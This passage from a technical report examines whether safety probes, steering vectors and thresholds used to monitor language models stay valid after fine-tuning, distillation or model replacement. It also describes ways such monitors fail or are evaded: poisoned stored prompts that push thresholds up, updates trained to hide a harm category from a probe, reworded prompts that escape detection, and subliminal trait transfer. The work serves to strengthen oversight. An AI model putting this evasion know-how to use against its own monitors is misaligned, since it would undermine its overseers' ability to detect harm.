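But descriptions may lose much of what the vectors contain. The Qwen researchers also turned their soft prompts into written instructions and tried both on the newer model. The soft prompts did better on 18 of the 20 sets of images, by an average of 2.3 points. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) also reports that written instructions with the same intent did not reproduce the effect of a soft prompt for maths. Hewitt and colleagues' descriptions probably did better because most of their concepts, such as brevity and flattery, are easy to put into words.

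A description can also work in the new model for reasons that people don't see. Suppose a company records that its word for brief answers means "lack" and uses that description with its next chatbot. If the answers are no longer short, the engineers can't tell why, because they never knew why "lack" had shortened them. If the answers are still short, an auditor who reads the record may think the word makes answers incomplete, and test for that instead of brevity. The company would do better to keep the example answers that defined the word, since people can read them and check any version of the model against them.

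## Can a concept be carried over to a distilled or replacement model?

A separately trained replacement is harder to work with than a fine-tuned model. The old probe can't run if the replacement's width differs, and if the number of layers differs, engineers don't know which new layer corresponds to the one the probe read.

Even models of the same shape use different coordinates. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so a probe fitted to one runs on the other without an error. But in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes between the two, and the probes did no better than guessing. To reuse a label on an unrelated model, engineers have to translate it into that model's coordinates. Distilled models are often easier, because the student usually starts as a copy of an existing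 base model.

### Distilled models

Tsatsos fitted probes to detect harmful prompts in four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He then applied the probes, unchanged, to the reasoning models that DeepSeek had made by training those same base models on text generated by R1. AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.010 on kinds of XSTest prompts that were not used to fit the probes, and by between −0.015 and +0.042 on a second dataset, OR-Bench.

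The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had nevertheless turned by 30 to 35 degrees. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", turned by similar amounts, so distillation didn't disturb the harm direction in particular. If the turn had only reduced the gap between safe and unsafe scores, as in the earlier worked example, the probes would have kept 82% to 86% of the separation available in the new models. They kept 88% to 98%, probably because part of the turn was in directions that the probes' weights ignore.

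The error rates at the default threshold were less reassuring. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign but harmful-sounding OR-Bench prompts when applied to the base models, and 38% to 68% when applied to the distilled models.

These results concern probes from the student's own base model. They may not carry over to a probe fitted to the teacher, R1, because the student receives only R1's text. Still, text can sometimes pass on an internal direction. Cloud and colleagues found that if a model told to love owls writes lists of numbers, a student trained on those lists can come to prefer owls too, an effect they called subliminal learning.

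Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain the effect with two vectors:

v_teacher = average of h(trait prompt + x) − h(neutral prompt + x)

v_student = average of h_student(neutral prompt + x) − h(neutral prompt + x)

Here x is a training prompt, h is the original model's activation and h_student is the activation after training. The first vector, the teacher's, measures how an instruction such as "You love cats" changes the model. The second, the student's, measures how training on the numbers changes it. During training, the student's vector came to point in much the same direction as the teacher's. When the researchers removed the teacher's vector while the teacher was writing the numbers, almost none of the preference reached the student. When they added the student's vector to the original model, the preference appeared without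 any training.

Subliminal learning works mainly when teacher and student start from the same model, and tests with trait vectors suggest why. Adding a trait vector to Qwen helped it predict the numbers Qwen had written under the influence of that trait, but adding OLMo's own vector for the same trait made OLMo worse at predicting those numbers. R1 and its small students started from different models, so subliminal learning probably did not pass R1's directions to them.

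The finding matters more to a developer who trains a model on the output of its own sibling. Blank and colleagues found that students learned even random vectors. If such a vector pointed partly along a frozen probe's weights, it would raise or lower all the probe's scores. The threshold would then be wrong, even though nobody had noticed a change in the model's behaviour. The risk may be small in ordinary training, since the effect was weaker and less consistent when the researchers trained all the weights instead of a small adapter.

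### Why unrelated models might share concepts

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their training data, objectives and types of input differ. If they are right, a new model should arrange prompts in roughly the same way as the old one, and a concept from the old model should be easy to find there.

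Their main evidence compares vision models with language models. For each of m images with captions, one can list the k most similar images according to the vision model and the k most similar captions according to the language model. The overlap between the two is

(1/mk) × Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|,

where N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two lists for item i. If the lists typically have 3 of 10 items in common, the overlap is 0.3. Huh and colleagues found that it grew as the models became more capable.

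Several papers from 2026 dispute how much this shows. Similarity scores tend to be higher for wider models. They also tend to be higher for deeper models, which have more pairs of layers to choose from, because researchers often report the best match among all pairs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects for both effects by comparing each score with the scores for randomly paired inputs. After this correction, measures of the overall arrangement lose most of their upward trend, but the overlap between neighbours still rises. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes the result as increasing agreement between models about which examples are neighbours, but not about the distances between them.

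Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, defend the possibility of wider convergence. They show that the correction can itself remove a trend when applied to the best match among many layers. When they fixed the layer in advance, the trend with model size kept its direction. They also reply to *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), which found that the overlap collapses on larger collections if k, the number of nearest neighbours compared, stays the same. The 10 nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 captions but the closest 0.01% of 100,000, so the same k is a much finer test on the larger collection. When they increased k in proportion to the collection, the overlap stayed fairly stable in most of their checks.

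Monitoring doesn't require the strongest form of the hypothesis. A probe can work if harmful prompts fall on the same side of a boundary in both models, even if the distances differ. A threshold also depends on the distances, so it requires a closer match between the models.

### Three ways to translate a probe

**Model stitching** learns a map from examples. Engineers run the same text through both models and fit a matrix P and a vector q so that

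h_old ≈ h_new P + q,

where h_old and h_new are the two models' activations. The old probe, with weights w and constant b, then gives the new model's activation the score w · (h_new P + q) + b. A steering vector has to go the other way, so it needs a second map, from the old model to the new one.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps in both directions between the activations of smaller and larger models of the same family. They added a penalty to encourage activations mapped to the other model and back to return to their original values. Over eight classification tasks, probes transferred from the 70-million-parameter Pythia model to the 160-million-parameter one did about as well as probes trained on the larger model. Steering vectors that made Gemma 2 answer in another language transferred less reliably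 between the 2B and 9B models, working well for some languages and badly for others.

SAE features for sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, carried over more consistently than features for meaning, which tended to transfer either well or poorly. Most labels used in oversight are about meaning, so engineers would have to check them individually. A map from a small model to a larger one covers only as many dimensions as the small model has. If the larger model represents a concept outside those dimensions, the translated SAE can't detect it.

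**A Procrustes rotation** is a stricter kind of map. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, fit it with the method that Hamilton and colleagues used to align word vectors from different decades. They use 600 unlabelled sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset and first subtract each model's average activation. If R is the resulting rotation from the old model to the new one, a prompt's score is

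(Rw) · (h_new − μ_new),

where μ_new is the new model's average activation on the 600 sentences. Engineers calculate Rw once and then use it like any other probe. When the models have different widths, R isn't a true rotation, but it still preserves lengths and angles within the part of the space that the sentences cover. That part has at most 599 dimensions.

**Relative representations**, which Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2023, need no map. Engineers choose a set of anchor examples, a₁ to a_k, and describe every input x by its angles to them:

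θᵢ(x) = arccos[h(x) · h(aᵢ) / (|h(x)| |h(aᵢ)|)].

With 300 anchors, each prompt is represented by 300 angles, one for each anchor, regardless of the model's width. A question about poisons might be 30 degrees from an anchor about toxic plants and 80 degrees from one about tax returns. Engineers train a probe on the old model's angles and then apply it to the new model's. Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers into one long vector before measuring the angles, so they don't have to match layers between models.

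Like Laakso and Cottrell's distances, the angles stay the same if a model's activations all rotate together. But they are measured from the zero point, so they change if all the activations shift together. In one test, Alpman and Altun tried a single-layer version of the method on attempts to smuggle instructions into a prompt. Its AUROC was 0.43, which is worse than guessing. Subtracting the average activation first raised it to 0.61.

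### How well translated probes work

Both studies measure how well a probe transfers as (AUROC of the translated probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of a probe trained on the new model − 0.5), where 0.5 is chance. The table gives Bakker and Louizos's averages. They moved probes among six models for the first three tasks and among four for the mathematics task.

| What the probe predicts | Trained on the new model | Translated | Share kept |
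|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer the model will choose in a quiz | at least 0.995 | 0.994 | 99% |
| Which answer is correct | 0.937 | 0.896 | 91% |
| Whether the model's reply is unsafe | 0.912 | 0.850 | 85% |
| Whether a maths solution will turn out right | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88% |

The probe chosen for each new model was the one that had transferred best among the other models, so the choice required labels from those models but none from the new one. In another test, a probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.948 on the 70-billion version, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model.

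The averages hide some complete failures. Every probe moved to Llama-3.2-3B for TruthfulQA, a set of quiz questions, did about as well as guessing, although a probe trained on that model worked well. The maths probe scored 0.524 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, where a newly trained probe reached 0.787. Probes for unsafe replies to one set of prompts scored 0.792 on OLMo-3-7B, 0.630 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.575 on GPT-OSS-20B. These three figures are imprecise because few of the replies were unsafe, but they are well below the average of 0.864 for the original group of models. Without labelled examples from the new model, a company could not be sure whether a transferred probe had failed.

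The anchored probes also performed nearly as well after fine-tuning. Across eight combinations of model and refusal training, their AUROC fell by an average of 0.001 to 0.042, compared with roughly 0.05 to 0.10 for ordinary probes. This comparison somewhat favors the anchored probes, because each one combined six layers, whereas the figures for ordinary probes average the results from each of those layers used separately. Anchored probes that used one layer at a time did worse than ordinary probes on the larger of the two models.

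Alpman and Altun tested the rotation on 30 pairs of models from four families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo). The table shows their results for the simplest kind of probe, whose direction is the difference between the average activations of the two groups. The AUROC figures come from the first 12 pairs, and the last column also includes the other 18.

| What the probe detects | Trained on the new model | Translated | Share kept, 12 pairs | Share kept, 18 pairs |
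|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (hh-rlhf) | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Unsafe prompts (XSTest) | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Hard maths problems | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| True statements (TruthfulQA) | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% | 86.6% |

More elaborate probes transferred less well. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, reached only 0.91 on XSTest after translation. It relies more on directions along which the old model's activations hardly vary, and these directions match less closely between models.

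A map that fits the anchor sentences more closely did not transfer probes better either. With 20,000 sentences, a flexible linear map fitted by ridge regression predicted activations with a cosine of 0.80 to the real ones, compared with 0.65 for the rotation. Yet its average AUROC over the four tasks was lower, at 0.870 compared with 0.891. Ordinary sentences vary a lot in topic but very little in, say, how harmful they are, so a flexible map can shrink the direction for harm almost to nothing and still reproduce the sentences well. The ridge map shrank the quarter of directions with the least variation about seven times as much as the quarter with the most. A rotation can't shrink any of the directions it carries over. A good fit on neutral text therefore gives an auditor no evidence that a safety label has carried over.

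Thresholds need resetting on suitable prompts. When Alpman and Altun set them to flag 5% of XSTest's safe prompts, the translated probes caught 81% of the unsafe ones, compared with 86% for probes trained on the new model. When they used harmless prompts from another collection instead, the false-positive rate on XSTest was 31% for translated probes and 27% for new ones. Most of that error came from the choice of prompts. Translated probes fell further behind when an attacker kept rewording a prompt to escape detection, catching 50% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 83% for new probes.

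A company that still has its labelled prompts may gain little from translating a probe to the new model. On XSTest, the translated probe did about as well as one trained on no more than 4 labelled examples from the new model. On hard maths problems, it did about as well as one trained on 57. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining the probe where possible and see translation as a stopgap for cases where the original texts are private, deleted or held by another company.

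### Where the two studies disagree

Alpman and Altun also rebuilt Bakker and Louizos's method and ran it on their 30 pairs. It kept 52% of above-chance AUROC, far below the 85% or more that Bakker and Louizos report. The rotation kept 76% with the same kind of probe and 94% with the simpler one.

Different anchors may explain much of the gap. Alpman and Altun used their 600 reading-comprehension sentences, while Bakker and Louizos take anchors from the task's training data. Bakker and Louizos also found that safety probes transferred less well to a new collection whose prompts lay further from the anchors, so those neutral sentences may have put their method at a disadvantage. Anchors closer to the task also helped the rotation, raising its AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.81 to 0.86. A fair comparison would give both methods the same task anchors and choice of source models.

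Both teams include company employees. Bakker and Louizos work at Qualcomm AI Research. Alpman works at RuneLab.ai and at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul, where Altun also works. The papers appeared in October and November 2026. Each team favours its own approach, so an outside replication would be more convincing than either team's comparison.

### Facts about the prompt and facts about the model

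All four concepts in Alpman and Altun's table describe the text, and a property of the text, such as whether a prompt is harmful, doesn't depend on which model reads it. Whether a model will flatter the user does depend on the model, so a second model may behave differently on the same prompt.

Suppose two chatbots each flatter the user on 50 of 100 prompts, and they behave alike on 78 of them. A perfect detector of the first chatbot's flattery would correctly flag 39 of the 50 prompts on which the second flatters and wrongly flag 11 of the other 50. Its AUROC for the second chatbot would be 0.78, even if the concept had carried over without loss.

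Alpman and Altun measured this with four models. They asked questions with and without a hint of what the user believed, and labelled a case as sycophantic if the model changed its answer to match that belief. A typical pair of models agreed on 78% of the labels. Logistic probes had an average AUROC of 0.82 on the model they were trained on and 0.62 after translation, a loss of more than 60% of their above-chance AUROC. The AUROC of the simpler probes fell from 0.78 to 0.71.

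To find out why, the researchers left each probe on its original model and measured how well it predicted the other model's behaviour. For logistic probes, AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.70 without any translation, so disagreement between the models accounted for about two-thirds of the loss and translation for the rest. For the simpler probes, translation accounted for about two-thirds. But on prompts where the user contradicted the answer both models would otherwise have given, disagreement between the models accounted for nearly all of the simpler probes' loss.

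A translated probe reads the new model's own activations, so if it had learned to recognise an internal sign that a model is about to give in to the user, it could be right about both models even when they behaved differently. But on the prompts where the user contradicted both models, the simpler probes predicted the second model's behaviour equally well (0.80) from either model's activations. This suggests that they had mostly learned which prompts tend to elicit flattery, much as Fomin and colleagues' probes had learned topics.

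The same distinction helps explain why Bakker and Louizos had more success with concepts that sound like behaviour. Their best result was for predicting which quiz answer a model would choose, using activations from just before it answered, when the choice was probably already represented. Their probes for unsafe replies used activations from the reply itself, so they were classifying text that already existed. A maths probe can partly succeed by recognising hard problems, which tend to be hard for every model.

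A company that changes models can reuse its labels for harmful prompts because they are still correct. Its labels for sycophancy describe what the old model did, so it has to run the new model and label what that model does.

### Concepts that only one model has

Translation starts from the old model's concepts, so it can't find one that exists only in the new model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, looked for such concepts by training crosscoders on pairs of models with different architectures. Ordinary crosscoders favour shared features, because each feature can help to reconstruct both models. The two researchers therefore divided the dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features:

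x_A ≈ Σ f_i d_i^A, summed over A's own features and the shared ones

x_B ≈ Σ f_i d_i^B, summed over B's own features and the shared ones

As before, f is a feature's activation and d is its direction in each model. Training doesn't push A's own features to become shared, because they aren't used to reconstruct B.

They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3-8B. Both Chinese models had features for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and steering with these features turned censorship of sensitive topics on or off. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. Strengthening it made the model assert American superiority, but weakening it had no interpretable effect. GPT-OSS had a feature that controlled whether it refused to reproduce copyrighted text.

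Some of the features that the divided crosscoder assigns to only one model probably exist in both. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, it found more of the 102 that belonged to only one model than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually also wrongly labeled more features as exclusive to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this tradeoff because they think a missed difference is worse for a safety audit than a false lead. They also tested the real models by transferring individual features between them with a stitching map and using another language model to judge whether steering had the same effect in both. The divided crosscoder's features were more likely to have a completely different effect after the transfer, as expected if the other model lacked the concept.

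The researchers also used the shared part of the dictionary to translate a steering vector. They took a sycophancy vector from Llama, found the shared features whose Llama directions were closest to it, and averaged those features' Qwen directions, giving more weight to closer matches. Adding the result to Qwen made it flatter users much as Llama did. This is compatible with Alpman and Altun's result, because two models can respond alike when steered towards flattery and still flatter on different prompts without steering.

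If a company replaced the DeepSeek model with GPT-OSS and carried over every label correctly, its vocabulary would still have no entry for the copyright feature, the mechanism that makes GPT-OSS refuse to reproduce a song.

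## How can labels be tied to their concepts again after an update?

A concept such as the copyright feature needs a new vocabulary entry, but most existing labels need less work. The table lists six steps, roughly from least to most effort, and shows which of the five possible changes each can fix.

| Step | Coordinates | Scale and offset | Activating inputs | Causal effect | Human definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
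| Re-measure with stored prompts | Detects | Detects | Detects, if the prompts include near misses | Detects, by steering | No |
| Reset the threshold | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Realign activations without labels | Yes | Not reliably | No | Sometimes, for a steering vector | No |
| Fit on a few labels | Yes | Roughly | Only for the kinds of input labelled | No | Only if the new labels follow the new definition |
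| Retrain on a full labelled set | Yes | Yes, with a new threshold | Yes, for inputs the set covers | Sometimes, by rebuilding the vector | Only if people relabel the set |
| Have people re-examine the label | No | No | Can rename the label to fit | Can rename the label to fit | Yes |

The ranking by effort isn't strict. If a company has kept its labelled prompts, retraining takes only computing time, unless the labels describe how the old model behaved, as they do for sycophancy.

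### Resetting the threshold

To reset a threshold, engineers run the stored harmless prompts through the updated model and choose the lowest threshold that flags no more than 1% of them. Shire and Kim tried this in the nine cells of their first group, where eight guardrails had failed closed. With the reset thresholds, false-positive rates on other harmless prompts averaged 0.98 to 1.02 times the target.

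Resetting the probe's threshold does not always restore the old detection rate. After Mistral 7B's update from base to chat version, the probe with its new threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts, down from 40%. For the other models, the detection rate ended close to or above its original level.

The company needs the text of the stored prompts, because their old scores don't apply to the new model. The prompts also have to resemble the ones used to set the original threshold. In an anonymous study that Shire and Kim cite, only harmless prompts from the same population could restore the rate.

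Using live traffic instead is riskier. One method keeps the threshold at the same rank among recent prompts, so the probe keeps flagging the same share of traffic. This worked well in Shire and Kim's tests as long as 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, there were too few flags to cover the harmful prompts, and the probe caught only 21% to 32% of them.

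Stored prompts are vulnerable too, if an attacker can add to them. A 1% threshold lets ten of 1,000 stored prompts trigger an alarm. If ten of the prompts are harmful and have very high scores, they account for all ten alarms and push the threshold above the score of every harmless prompt. In Shire and Kim's tests, the probe then caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

### Realigning activations

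Resetting the threshold can't help if the concept's direction has rotated. Duan tested a repair for this that needs only unlabelled prompts. As in model stitching, a map fitted on those prompts converts the new model's activations back into the old model's, so the frozen probe can score them.

Duan fitted one map for each combination of model, update and layer, so every probe at a layer could share it. In 105 of the experiment's 216 cells, the probe had not degraded enough to need repair. Realignment repaired the other 111: 51 for personal data, 27 for harmful prompts, 24 for high-stakes situations and 9 for refusal-compliance.

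Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70. This standard is lenient, since a probe that once scored 0.95 could pass with 0.71, but the typical repair did much better. The update had lowered the AUROC of the personal-data probes by 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on a real correspondence between the two versions of the model.

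The same experiment also allowed for three more demanding repairs: rescaling the scores, fitting a small classifier to a few labels, and retraining the probe. No cell needed any of them. However, rescaling normally leaves AUROC unchanged, so Duan's standard could hardly have shown that a probe needed it.

Shire and Kim judged realignment by the false-positive rate at the old threshold and got much worse results. They tried a ridge map and a Procrustes rotation, because Duan does not say how the maps were fitted. The ridge map left the rate too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases, nine from each of the two groups of public updates and nine from the Mistral fine-tuning runs. The rotation did so in 6, 4 and 3 of the nine cases in these groups, respectively.

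These results are compatible with Duan's. Many of Duan's probes had lost their ranking, and the maps restored it. None of Shire and Kim's probes had become stale by Duan's criteria, so there was no ranking to repair. Duan does not report the false-positive rate at the old threshold, so the repaired probes may have had the same problem.

A map can easily restore a probe's ranking of prompts but leave its old threshold wrong. A ridge map tends to shrink activations, as it did when Alpman and Altun translated probes between models. Suppose a map undoes a rotation in the earlier worked example but shrinks every score to 80% of its old value. AUROC is still 0.983, but at the old threshold of 2.33 the probe flags 0.2% of harmless prompts instead of 1%, and 53% of harmful ones instead of 75%.

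Shrinkage may not be the whole explanation. Shire and Kim predicted how much each kind of map would change the spread of the scores, but their prediction failed. After a Procrustes rotation, changes in the mean and spread of the harmless scores accounted for the remaining error in every case. After a ridge map, they did so in only 56% to 63% of cases for the public updates. In a separate test with a ridge map fitted to different prompts, the false-positive rate was at least as close to its target as without repair in all seven updates.

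Realignment may also restore the ranking less often than Duan's perfect record suggests. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous study of OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 4B in which realignment without labels closed much of the gap between frozen and refitted probes, but sometimes performed worse than the refitted probe or even the frozen one.

### What to do first

Together, the two experiments suggest checking the ranking and the threshold separately, and leaving the threshold until last:

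1. Run the stored harmless prompts and the labelled prompts of both kinds through the updated model. Measure AUROC and both error rates at the old threshold.
2. If AUROC has held, leave the probe alone and go to step 4.
3. If AUROC has fallen, refit the probe on the stored labelled prompts. If those are missing but the old model is still available, realign the activations instead.
4. Reset the threshold on harmless prompts, and count how many harmful prompts the probe still catches.
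5. Test the probe on near misses, such as rude but harmless prompts. If the label also belongs to a steering vector, steer with it at several strengths.
6. If the probe still fails, or if it now flags prompts that don't fit its label, ask people to re-examine the label.

Duan recommends realigning probes by default and retraining only those that remain stale. When a company still has usable labels, though, retraining the probe seems better, because it needs no old activations and fits the probe directly to the new model instead of through an imperfect map. Step 4 is necessary either way, because a retrained or realigned probe gives scores on a different scale.

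A company that has lost its old labels can compromise by collecting a handful of new ones. In the earlier example with 4,096 equally variable dimensions, a probe fitted from scratch to 25 harmful and 25 harmless prompts would reach an AUROC of only about 0.64. Real activations vary much less evenly, so a few examples can work better than that, as they did for Alpman and Altun on XSTest. But a set that small can't include many kinds of near miss, so step 5 matters more.

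The labelled prompts in step 1 should cover each category of harm separately. Shire and Kim trained updates to hide one category from the probe. For one of the three categories they tried, three of five updates cut detection by at least 10 percentage points without triggering either their estimate of the false-positive rate or the AUROC check. Testing each category with 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts revealed the loss, but they designed this test after seeing the attack succeed.

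### Holding a concept still during training

A developer who controls the training can try to prevent the change instead. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, did this for refusal. At each layer, they took the average activation on malicious instructions minus the average on harmless ones and scaled the result to length 1. This refusal direction, r, drifted throughout ten passes over the fine-tuning data, most sharply during the first. The researchers then added a penalty to the usual training loss:

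loss = prediction loss + α × Σ |r · x_new − r · x_old|,

where x_old and x_new are the activations for the same token before and during fine-tuning, and the sum covers every layer and every token of the answer. A larger α holds the activations more firmly. Unlike the KL penalties in the agent games, which limit changes to the output as a whole, this one protects a single chosen direction.

They fine-tuned three chat models on logic and maths problems mixed with general dialogue. The table shows how often the models failed to refuse harmful requests, averaged over six sets that included jailbreaks.

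| Fine-tuning | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 6% | 19% |
| Ordinary | 61% | 71% | 69% |
| Light penalty throughout | 29% | 63% | 36% |
| Strong penalty first, then ordinary training | 20% | 38% | 34% |
| The same, with 1,000 safety examples added | 13% | 9% | 18% |

In every row with a penalty, accuracy on the reasoning task stayed within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning. The safety examples account for part of the reduction in the last row, since adding them to ordinary fine-tuning without any penalty cut Llama 2's rate from 61% to 35%.

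When Du and colleagues held the direction still by keeping the strong penalty on throughout training, the models refused more harmful requests but gained less from the training. They avoided this by dropping the penalty after an initial phase, but that phase took about four extra passes over the data for the Llama models and sixteen for Qwen2. Using the safety examples roughly halved the number of extra passes.

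This drawback is notable because the penalty restricts only one direction per layer, out of 4,096 in the Llama models. A vocabulary with hundreds of labels would need hundreds of penalties, and nobody has shown that a model could still learn well under all of them. A penalty also preserves a label that was wrong from the start, and might stop the model from learning a better version of the concept.

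In principle, the method suits frozen probes, because a probe along r depends only on r · x and the penalty keeps that number near its old value. However, Du and colleagues did not test frozen probes or thresholds, and the penalty applies only to the training texts. Behaviour should also be tested separately, because in the weight-editing study by Glass and colleagues, the removed behaviour came back even though the edit stayed almost intact.

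### Compatible updates in image search

Engineers who run image search systems have faced a similar problem for longer. These systems store a vector for every image and compare each new query with them. A new model produces vectors that don't match the stored ones, so engineers would normally have to process every image again, which they call backfilling. *Learning Along the Arrow of Time* (2025) states that, to avoid this, queries encoded by the new model should work at least as well on the old stored vectors as the old model's queries did.

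In *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020) proposed training the new model so that its vectors are directly comparable with the old ones, even if the two models' architectures differ. They kept the old model's classifier fixed and required the new vectors to work with it. They report that in face recognition this made it unnecessary to recompute stored vectors with the new model (backfilling), without a loss of accuracy.

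According to the later paper *λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation Learning* (2025), however, compatible models frequently perform worse than models trained independently, because the compatibility constraint limits what they can learn. Some researchers therefore give the new model extra dimensions for new classes and keep only the old classes aligned. The same approach could make room for new concepts in a language model.

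Other methods leave the new model unconstrained and translate its output. *Standardized Tolerance for Adaptive Reuse and Repair* (2026) lists adapters that map new queries into the old space and converters that translate stored vectors between models. *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (2026) also projects an updated model's queries into the older collection's space. These methods resemble realignment, where the old probes take the place of the stored images.

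Scores from compatible vectors can still need rescaling. *RELAY* (2026) studies the period when a system is replacing its old vectors. Calibrating the scores separately for each version improved results in 33 of 39 combinations of method and upgrade, without changing the vectors. This is much like resetting a probe's threshold after realignment.

To copy the method of Shen and colleagues, a language-model developer could keep the old probes fixed during fine-tuning and penalise the model whenever they misclassified the stored prompts. The developer would have to test the result on prompts left out of training, since the probes might stay accurate only on the prompts used in training. Alternatively, the developer could let the model's representation of the concept change and refit the probe during training. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), refitted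 probes turned by up to about 90 degrees while the concept stayed readable.

### Who writes the new labels?

Refitting and retraining depend on labels, and if a company has its newest model write them, a concept's meaning can change without the tests showing it. Suppose the new model treats rude requests as harmful. The company refits its "harmful request" probe on 4,000 prompts labelled by that model, then tests the probe on another 1,000 that the model also labelled. The probe does very well because the model's activations and its labels reflect the same view of harm, even though "harmful request" now covers rudeness.

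Such changes can add up over several updates, even if each update looks safe. Suppose each new model's labels match the previous model's on 97% of prompts. After five updates, the labels would still match the originals on about 87% of prompts if the disagreements are random, because some later ones cancel earlier ones, and on 85% if every model moves the boundary in the same direction. The company would notice only by comparing the latest labels with the original human ones.

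Researchers already rely on model-written labels. The safety probes in Bakker and Louizos's study were trained on labels from Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe. The probes' AUROC therefore measures agreement with Llama Guard, which may differ from agreement with people. Shire and Kim excluded Llama Guard updates from their main tests because Meta had changed the model's list of hazards between releases. A team that relabelled its prompts with each new release would bring those changes into its own vocabulary.

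Human labels can shift too. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) describe a tool they built to help people write criteria for judging a model's answers. Users grade some of the answers, and the tool uses those grades to choose among automatic graders. The researchers noticed that people need criteria to grade answers, but grading changes their idea of what the criteria should be, which the researchers call criteria drift. Some criteria depended on the particular answers people had seen.

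Labels collected before and after an update are hard to compare because the graders' standards may change too. For example, graders may become stricter about flattery after seeing a subtler kind in the new model's answers. If their labels then match the "flattery" probe's output less often, either the model or the graders may have changed. The graders' new standard might be better than the old one, in which case the company should adopt it deliberately and relabel its old examples to match.

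A company can separate the two causes by mixing old examples into the new grading session without telling the graders which ones they are. Suppose graders change 4% of their labels when they regrade examples a week later, but disagree with 10% of the old labels after the update. The old examples are the same, so the difference suggests that the graders' standard has changed. The 4% is a no-change control, like the shuffled texts in research on word meanings.

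### Fixed examples and how they age

The simplest protection against circular labels is a fixed set of human-labelled anchor examples, along with a written definition of the concept. The company runs every new model version on this set and compares the results with the human labels. A newer model can help label other data, but it never changes the anchor labels.

A fixed set of anchor prompts gradually stops resembling what users send. Bakker and Louizos found that their safety probes transferred less well to prompts far from the anchors, which is some evidence of how much this could matter. When they trained and tested the probes on Toxic-chat, a collection of real conversations, probes moved to another model had an average AUROC of 0.836. When the training prompts and anchors came from BeaverTails, a curated collection, the average on Toxic-chat was only 0.651. The two collections differ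 in more than age, but a set of prompts from 2024 might match what users send in 2028 just as badly.

Public examples can also end up in a model's training data, which may make a probe look more stable on them than on other prompts. Shire and Kim removed 7,598 examples from one safety dataset because their opening prompts matched the study's prompts word for word. They later found 763 of the study's prompts elsewhere in the conversations used for the longest training run. Their results held when they excluded the affected items, but a company should still keep at least part of its anchor set private.

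A company could add a new batch of human-labelled prompts at each update, keep the old batches, and run both model versions on everything. Replacing the whole set would make it impossible to compare new results with old ones. If a probe does worse on the new batch with both versions, the prompts have changed, and if it does worse only with the new version, the model has changed.

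## How should concept versions be recorded, and what can an auditor conclude after an update?

A company can compare two model versions properly only if it still has the prompts, threshold and written definition it used for the first. Medicine has had a similar problem for decades, because doctors and computers have to interpret diagnoses recorded under older editions of a coding system. Medicine's rules for changing a vocabulary while keeping old records interpretable suit concept vocabularies fairly well.

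### Rules from medicine and biology

*Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century* (Cimino, 1998) lists twelve requirements, which *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* describes as foundational for clinical terminologies. The most useful one here is concept permanence, which lets editors rename or retire a concept but not change its meaning.

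Editors can rename "pacemaker" to "implantable pacemaker" when they add a separate concept for percutaneous pacemakers, because the original concept's meaning hasn't changed. But they can't rename "non-A-non-B hepatitis" to "hepatitis C", because a patient who received the older diagnosis in 1980 may have had something else. They also can't delete the older diagnosis, even if doctors no longer use it, because the 1980 records still refer to it.

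Cimino also recommends identifiers that carry no meaning. If code 1280 shows that a disease belongs to group 1200, editors have to change the code when they move the disease to another group. An identifier such as "harm-layer16" would have the same weakness, because engineers may later find that another layer works better.

Another requirement rules out catch-all terms such as "not elsewhere classified", whose meaning shrinks whenever editors add a more specific term. Suppose a company has probes for weapons, fraud and "other harm". If it adds a probe for defamation, "other harm" no longer covers defamation, even though nobody has edited its definition.

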